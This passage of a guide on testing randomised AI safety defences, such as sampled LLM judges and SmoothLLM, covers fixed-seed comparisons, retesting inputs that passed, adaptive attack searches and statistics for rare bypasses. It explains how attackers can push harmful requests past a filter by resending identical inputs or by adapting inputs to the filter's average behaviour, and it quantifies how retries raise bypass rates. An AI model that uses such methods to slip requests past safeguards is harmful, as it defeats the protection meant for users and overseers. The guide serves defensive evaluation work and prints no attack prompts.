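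When successes are this rare, people can read every flagged reply instead. For 100 requests with 1,000 attempts each, a scorer that flags one harmless reply in a thousand would produce about 100 false successes for them to read, plus any real ones it flagged. Finding the successes the scorer missed would take far more work, because they would be scattered among the nearly 100,000 replies it marked harmless.

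## How can one test whether a defence depends on its randomness?

An evaluator can test whether a defence depends on its randomness by comparing it with a copy whose random choices stay the same from run to run. If inputs adapted to each version succeed equally often, the protection comes from something other than randomness. The comparison is only useful if nothing else differs between the versions and the test is large enough to tell a real difference from chance.

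Official guidance doesn't yet cover this kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026, covering only benchmarks that software runs and scores. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for independent evaluators. This guide leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards, but its advice on repeated runs and record-keeping still applies.

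### Setting up the runs

The evaluator first fixes the defence's model version, prompt, threshold, temperature and any limit on reasoning. The network's guide recommends recording the provider and the version of the test code as well, because companies may serve the same model with different numerical precision or context lengths. The guide also suggests running a small trial first to catch errors before paying for the full test.

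The test set should contain harmful inputs, attacked versions of them, and harmless inputs. The evaluator stores each text and runs the defence on it n times. The unattacked harmful inputs show how often repetition alone gets a harmful input past the defence, and the harmless ones give the false-alarm rate. If the test compares two versions of a defence, alternating between them ensures that an unannounced update affects both.

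The next step is to vary one source of randomness at a time.

| Source of randomness | What the evaluator changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling in the defence | The defence's seed | The stored text and the server's batch size |
| Rounding on the server | The batch size | The stored text and the defence's seed |
| Answering model | The answering model's seed | The prompt, the defence's seed and the scorer's seed |
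| Attack program | The attack program's seed | The harmful request and all other seeds |
| Scorer | The scorer's seed | The stored reply |

*The Instability of Safety* reports that more prompts changed labels across all 20 settings than across the five seeds at any one temperature, so the figure for all 20 settings would overstate the effect of the seed alone.

Monteuuis and colleagues varied several sources of randomness separately. Changing the answering model's temperature from 0 to 1 moved the attack success rate by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Changing the attack program's seed moved it by up to 20 points in most tests and by 50 in some Best-of-N tests, partly because one changed result in a ten-prompt test moves the rate by ten points. They conclude that papers comparing attacks don't need to report these two settings, since the ranking of the attacks stayed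 the same. That seems too lenient for comparing two defences, because an 18-point change could easily create or hide a difference between them.

Sources of randomness can also interact. Attack programs often use a scorer to choose which prompts to keep. In most tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, the scorer's temperature changed the final result by at most 8 points, but in Best-of-N tests with the larger scorer, it changed the result by up to 30 points. They suggest that the noise compounds when the same model scores both the search and the final results. Varying one source at a time can miss such effects, so the evaluator should also run the whole system with every source active.

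### Building a fixed version

Lucas and colleagues made their fixed versions by resetting the random generator to the same seed before every prediction. An evaluator can do the same for an LLM judge that samples its verdicts, and use batch-invariant kernels so that rounding differences don't change the verdict. For SmoothLLM, the evaluator would reuse the same random numbers for the character changes and for sampling the replies. A hundred runs on one input should then all give the same verdict.

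A single fixed version can be unusually good or bad by luck, especially if its seed sets one threshold for every message, so it is better to average the results of perhaps 20 fixed versions with different seeds. On a single attempt, this average should match the random version's catch rate. If the gap is too large to be chance, the fixed versions differ from the random one in some way besides the fixed seed.

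Setting a sampled judge's temperature to zero changes how often it blocks each input, so the result isn't a fixed version of the same judge. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1, for an average score of 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it is right on every question where that chance was above 1/2, and its score rises to 75%. A judge whose chances of catching each attack were spread the same way would seem to improve by eight percentage points at temperature zero.

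A tester can build versions between a fixed seed and full randomness by cycling through two, three or more seeds. Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure, using up to 100 seeds. An attacker who resends one message to a version with k seeds gets at most k different draws, so the catch rate stops falling after k attempts. Testing these versions with adapted inputs shows how many different draws an attack can get past before it starts to fail.

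### Retesting the inputs that passed

The evaluator retests the inputs that passed once, counting only the new runs, to find out how many passed by luck.

The evaluator should also rerun a control group chosen at random from the whole test set. If the selected inputs pass no more often than the controls, their first success was luck. If they pass every time, the defence has a consistent weakness to them. If the controls' pass rate has changed since the first set of runs by more than chance would explain, the provider may have updated the model, and the two sets are no longer comparable.

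### Adapting inputs to each version

Repeating identical inputs tests only an attacker who doesn't adapt. To test one who does, the evaluator runs two searches with the same number of queries. In the first, the evaluator looks for inputs that pass a version of the defence fixed to a single seed. In the second, the evaluator looks for inputs with the highest average pass rate over many seeds. The evaluator then tests both sets of inputs on both the fixed and the randomised versions.

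The final test needs requests and seeds that were not used to design the search. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes tuning a method on the data used to report its results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. In its guide, the network suggests using two to five items for first experiments, then 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final result. It also says that the absolute sizes usually matter more than the percentages. If bypasses are rare, 20% of a small test set would be far too little.

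A defence can also look strong because the search for attacks was weak. Lucas and colleagues propose a check for this called a subspace grid-sweep. It limits an attack on an image to a few directions of change, tries a regular grid of points in those directions, and compares the successes with those of an ordinary guided search. On an undefended classifier, a single guided search found 92% of the vulnerable images that any method had found. On a classifier defended by k-Winners-Take-All, the guided search found 63%, while the grid found 95%. The defence had made weak points harder to find without removing most of them.

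This check is simpler with a fixed defence, since each point needs only one run. An evaluator of a text filter could similarly test every combination of a small set of rewordings and check whether the guided search finds the ones that pass. Lucas and colleagues also suggest attacking both the randomised and fixed versions with a search that uses only the defence's verdicts. If the search does much better against the fixed version, the randomness may have been hiding a weakness. They leave testing this idea to future work.

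### Reading the results

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Inputs that passed once do no better than the controls on fresh runs | The first success was luck |
| Inputs that passed once pass on every fresh run | The defence has a consistent weakness, which voting won't fix |
| The random version's catch rate falls under exact repeats and the fixed version's holds | The random version is exposed to retries |
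| Both catch rates hold under exact repeats | Verdicts rarely change on these inputs |
| Inputs adapted to each version succeed equally often against it | Randomness was not the source of protection |
| Inputs adapted to one seed fail on other seeds, but inputs adapted to the average succeed | Randomness stops only attackers who don't average over it |
| Even inputs adapted to the average do worse than inputs adapted to a fixed version | Unpredictability gives some protection, or the search against the random version was too weak |
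| Neither search finds anything | The defence is strong or both searches were weak |

A defence can match several rows at once. It may be exposed to retries and still gain some protection from unpredictability.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator runs a sampled judge ten times on each of 200 attacked inputs. The judge always blocks 160 of them and blocks the other 40 about half the time, so its average catch rate is 90%. The evaluator then works out what happens when an attacker sends the same input repeatedly. The numbers are invented, and the fixed and cycling results are averages over many choices of seed.

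| Version | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cycles through two seeds | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Cycles through three seeds | 90% | 85% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Random | 90% | 85% | 82.5% | 80% |

The random version is exposed to retries, but the damage is limited to the 40 inputs on which its verdict varies.

On the first run, 20 inputs pass. The evaluator runs each of them ten more times, and they pass on 100 of the 200 fresh runs. Twenty controls pass on 20 of their 200 runs. The selected inputs pass five times as often as the controls, so luck alone does not explain their first successes. They still fail on half of the fresh runs, so they are not reliable attacks.

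The evaluator now takes 100 new harmful requests and runs both searches on each.

| Inputs adapted to | Pass rate, fixed version | Pass rate, random version |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed version's seed | 80% | 20% |
| The average over 20 seeds | 55% | 54% |

The fair comparison is between the best attack on each version, 80% against 54%. Comparing 80% with 20% would exaggerate the benefit of randomness, because the inputs in the first row were not designed for the random version. With ten runs per input on the random version, the 95% interval for the 26-point gap between the best attacks is about 17 to 35 points, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the gap. The interval doesn't account for a lucky choice of seed, so the evaluator should repeat the first search with several seeds. A better search against the random version could also narrow the gap.

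Unpredictability may protect this judge only from an attacker who gets one or two attempts. Suppose the 54% comes from 90 requests whose adapted inputs each pass 60% of the time and 10 whose inputs never pass. Submitting the same input up to twice then succeeds on 76% of requests, and up to three times on 84%, which is more than the 80% for the fixed version.

### When a hosted service has no seed setting

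Some providers still offer a seed, but others are withdrawing it. Cohere documents one for its chat models but warns that model updates may invalidate it. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the user who reported the missing seed setting added that OpenAI's older interface marks it as deprecated. OpenAI's fingerprint code also changes when the request's settings change, so it can be used to detect updates only by comparing requests with identical settings.

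Without a seed, an evaluator can still measure flip rates, retest inputs that passed, and compare exact repeats with reworded attempts. The evaluator can also imitate a fixed version by storing the first verdict on each text and returning it whenever that exact text is repeated. Storing the first two or three verdicts and cycling through them imitates a version with two or three seeds. Both methods work for any search that uses only the service's verdicts.

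The stored runs already give the result for exact repeats, so the imitation is more useful for adapted inputs. One search can accept a candidate after a single stored verdict, while the other averages several new verdicts before deciding. If inputs from the first search pass much less often on fresh runs, many of its successes were due to chance.

However, a slightly reworded text gets an unrelated draw, so the evaluator can't test the defence against an attacker who knows a seed that the service uses for every message. The evaluator also can't separate the effects of sampling from those of rounding, routing between servers or hidden reasoning. They can at most repeat a set of control inputs at different times of day and on different dates, and report all the remaining variation together.

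### How many runs and inputs are needed

More runs per input and more inputs reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Miller divides the variance of an average score into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from random variation in the answers to the same question. For a defence tested on K inputs with n runs each, the variance of the average catch rate is

(between-input variance + within-input variance / n) / K

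For block-or-pass verdicts, the within-input variance is the average of p(1 − p), where p is an input's catch probability. This is half the two-run flip rate. In the invented example, the between-input variance is 0.04 and the within-input variance is 0.05. This table shows the standard errors in percentage points.

| Inputs | Runs per input | Total runs | Standard error for similar inputs in general | Standard error for these inputs only |
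|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the goal is to estimate the catch rate on similar inputs in general, running the defence ten times on each of 200 inputs instead of once reduces the standard error only from 2.1 to 1.5 points. Even unlimited runs on those inputs would leave it at 1.4. Using the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different inputs would reduce it to 0.7.

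The last column ignores between-input variance because it concerns only the inputs in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, makes this distinction for benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population. Comparing the random and fixed versions on the same stored inputs also concerns a fixed set, so repeated runs help more here. Neither standard error accounts for an attacker who adapts.

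Repeated runs are also the only way to learn how the catch rate will change with retries. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks, used three runs per input because a single run can't measure noise. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, but on one set they were more consistent on each individual question and varied more from question to question. Retries would affect two filters with those patterns very differently, even if their average catch rates were the same.

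An evaluator can estimate both variances from the stored verdicts. If an input passes on s of n runs, the estimate of its within-input variance is

s(n − s) / [n(n − 1)]

Averaging this over all inputs gives the within-input variance. The variance of the inputs' observed catch rates overstates the between-input variance because it includes noise from the limited number of runs. Subtracting the within-input variance divided by n corrects for this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) stresses that such corrections matter when there are few runs per question.

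Ten runs still give only a rough estimate of each input's bypass probability. An input that never passes in ten runs could have a bypass probability as high as 26%, and one with a bypass probability of 5% has a 60% chance of never passing.

#### Comparing two defences

Testing two defences on the same inputs removes much of the between-input variance, because some inputs are hard for both. Miller's formula gives the number of inputs needed to detect a true difference of size δ 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

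K ≈ 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/n + σ₂²/n) / δ²

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the defences' within-input variances, and ω² is the variance across inputs of the difference between their catch probabilities. If σ₁² and σ₂² are both 0.05 and ω² is 0.02, detecting a five-point difference takes about 380 inputs with one run each or about 95 with ten runs each. Repeated runs help much more in comparing two defences than in estimating a single catch rate. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

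#### Inputs that aren't independent

These formulas assume that the inputs are independent. Two hundred attacked inputs made with five attack methods provide less evidence than 200 unrelated ones, because a defence that misses one input from a method will often miss others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered errors were about three times as large as the ordinary ones. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library that calculates these intervals, wrongly attributes that factor to repeated sampling of the same question.

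*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are only a few groups, which is a problem for benchmarks with only 2 to 10 sources. If the inputs come from only five attack methods, adding more inputs from those methods would do little to help, so the evaluator should add more methods or limit the conclusion to those five.

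Monteuuis and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as though every combination of prompt and attack seed were an independent observation. Five seeds for the same prompt usually give related results, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Averaging the runs for each input before calculating the interval across inputs avoids this problem.

If a scorer's errors differ between the two defences, adding more inputs won't correct the resulting bias, so a test that relies on a scorer still needs human labels for both defences.

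### Rare bypasses

When a defence blocks an input in every test run, the evaluator needs an upper limit on how often it might fail. If the input has bypass probability b, the chance of seeing no bypass in n runs is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for b gives the 95% upper limit, about 3/n. Zero bypasses in 300 runs are thus consistent with a bypass probability of 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 63% chance of at least one bypass.

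More generally, after n runs with no bypass, the upper limit on the chance of success within N attempts is

1 − 0.05^(N/n)

| Runs with no bypass | Upper limit for 10 attempts | Upper limit for 100 attempts | Upper limit for 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

To show that repeating an exact input 100 times has less than a 5% chance of bypassing the defence, an evaluator needs about 5,800 runs of that input without a bypass. Few evaluators can do this many runs for every input, so it makes sense to test a few of the most harmful ones.

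Testing 30 inputs ten times each gives weaker evidence about the average bypass rate than testing 300 different inputs once each. If the defence always gives the same verdict on the same text, the ten runs of each input count as one observation, and the upper limit on the average bypass rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

The common formula for a confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is misleading for rare events. With no bypasses, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the defence were perfect. With one bypass in 300 runs, it gives a range from below zero to 1.0%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which Monteuuis and colleagues used because it works for proportions near 0 and 1, runs from 0.06% to 1.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the common formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred data points. It also notes that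 the Wilson interval assumes independent data and describes a Bayesian alternative for grouped questions.

### Estimating success over N attempts

Subtracting the earlier estimate of the catch rate over N attempts from one gives the attacker's chance of success. For an input that passed on s of n stored runs, this is

1 − C(n − s, N) / C(n, N)

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this method for measuring how often a model solves a programming problem within several tries. Putting the observed pass rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is simpler but gives results that are too low on average, as it did in the SABER tests. For an input that passed on one of ten runs, it gives 41% for five attempts, while the unbiased estimate is 50%.

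The evaluator should calculate the estimate separately for each input and then average the results. The estimate requires n to be at least N. When the two are equal, each input's estimate is 100% if it ever passed and 0% if it didn't, so the average is unbiased but noisy. Estimating success over more attempts than the test contains requires a model such as SABER and its assumptions.

The runs must also be independent draws for the same input. Treating ten rewordings of an attack as ten runs of one input breaks this condition, and if the attacker learned from each block, the order of the attempts matters too. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against a similar mistake in software testing, where people apply the formula to several tests of one program instead of to several programs.

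### What a report should state

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), recommends stating whether a result describes a single trial or a situation where users ask for the same thing in hundreds of ways. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74 to 89%, so a system that scores 83 may be no worse than one that scores 87. It advises keeping jailbreak prompts and methods out of public reports and sharing them securely with developers or government institutes that can use them to improve safety.

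A report on a random defence should state:

- the model version, provider, prompt, threshold, temperature and dates of the runs, with any sensitive details withheld
- the number of inputs, the number of attack methods behind them, and the number of runs per input
- which sources of randomness varied and which stayed fixed
- the false-alarm rate, and the catch rate for one attempt and for N attempts, specifying exact repeats or variants
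- the share of harmful inputs that the defence blocked always, sometimes and never
- how often inputs that passed once passed again on fresh runs, compared with unselected controls
- how inputs adapted to each version performed on both, with the number of queries and what the attacker could see
- the scorer's temperature, the number of verdicts required for a success, and the scorer's error rates
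- confidence intervals that treat repeated runs as groups, with an upper limit wherever the test found no bypasses
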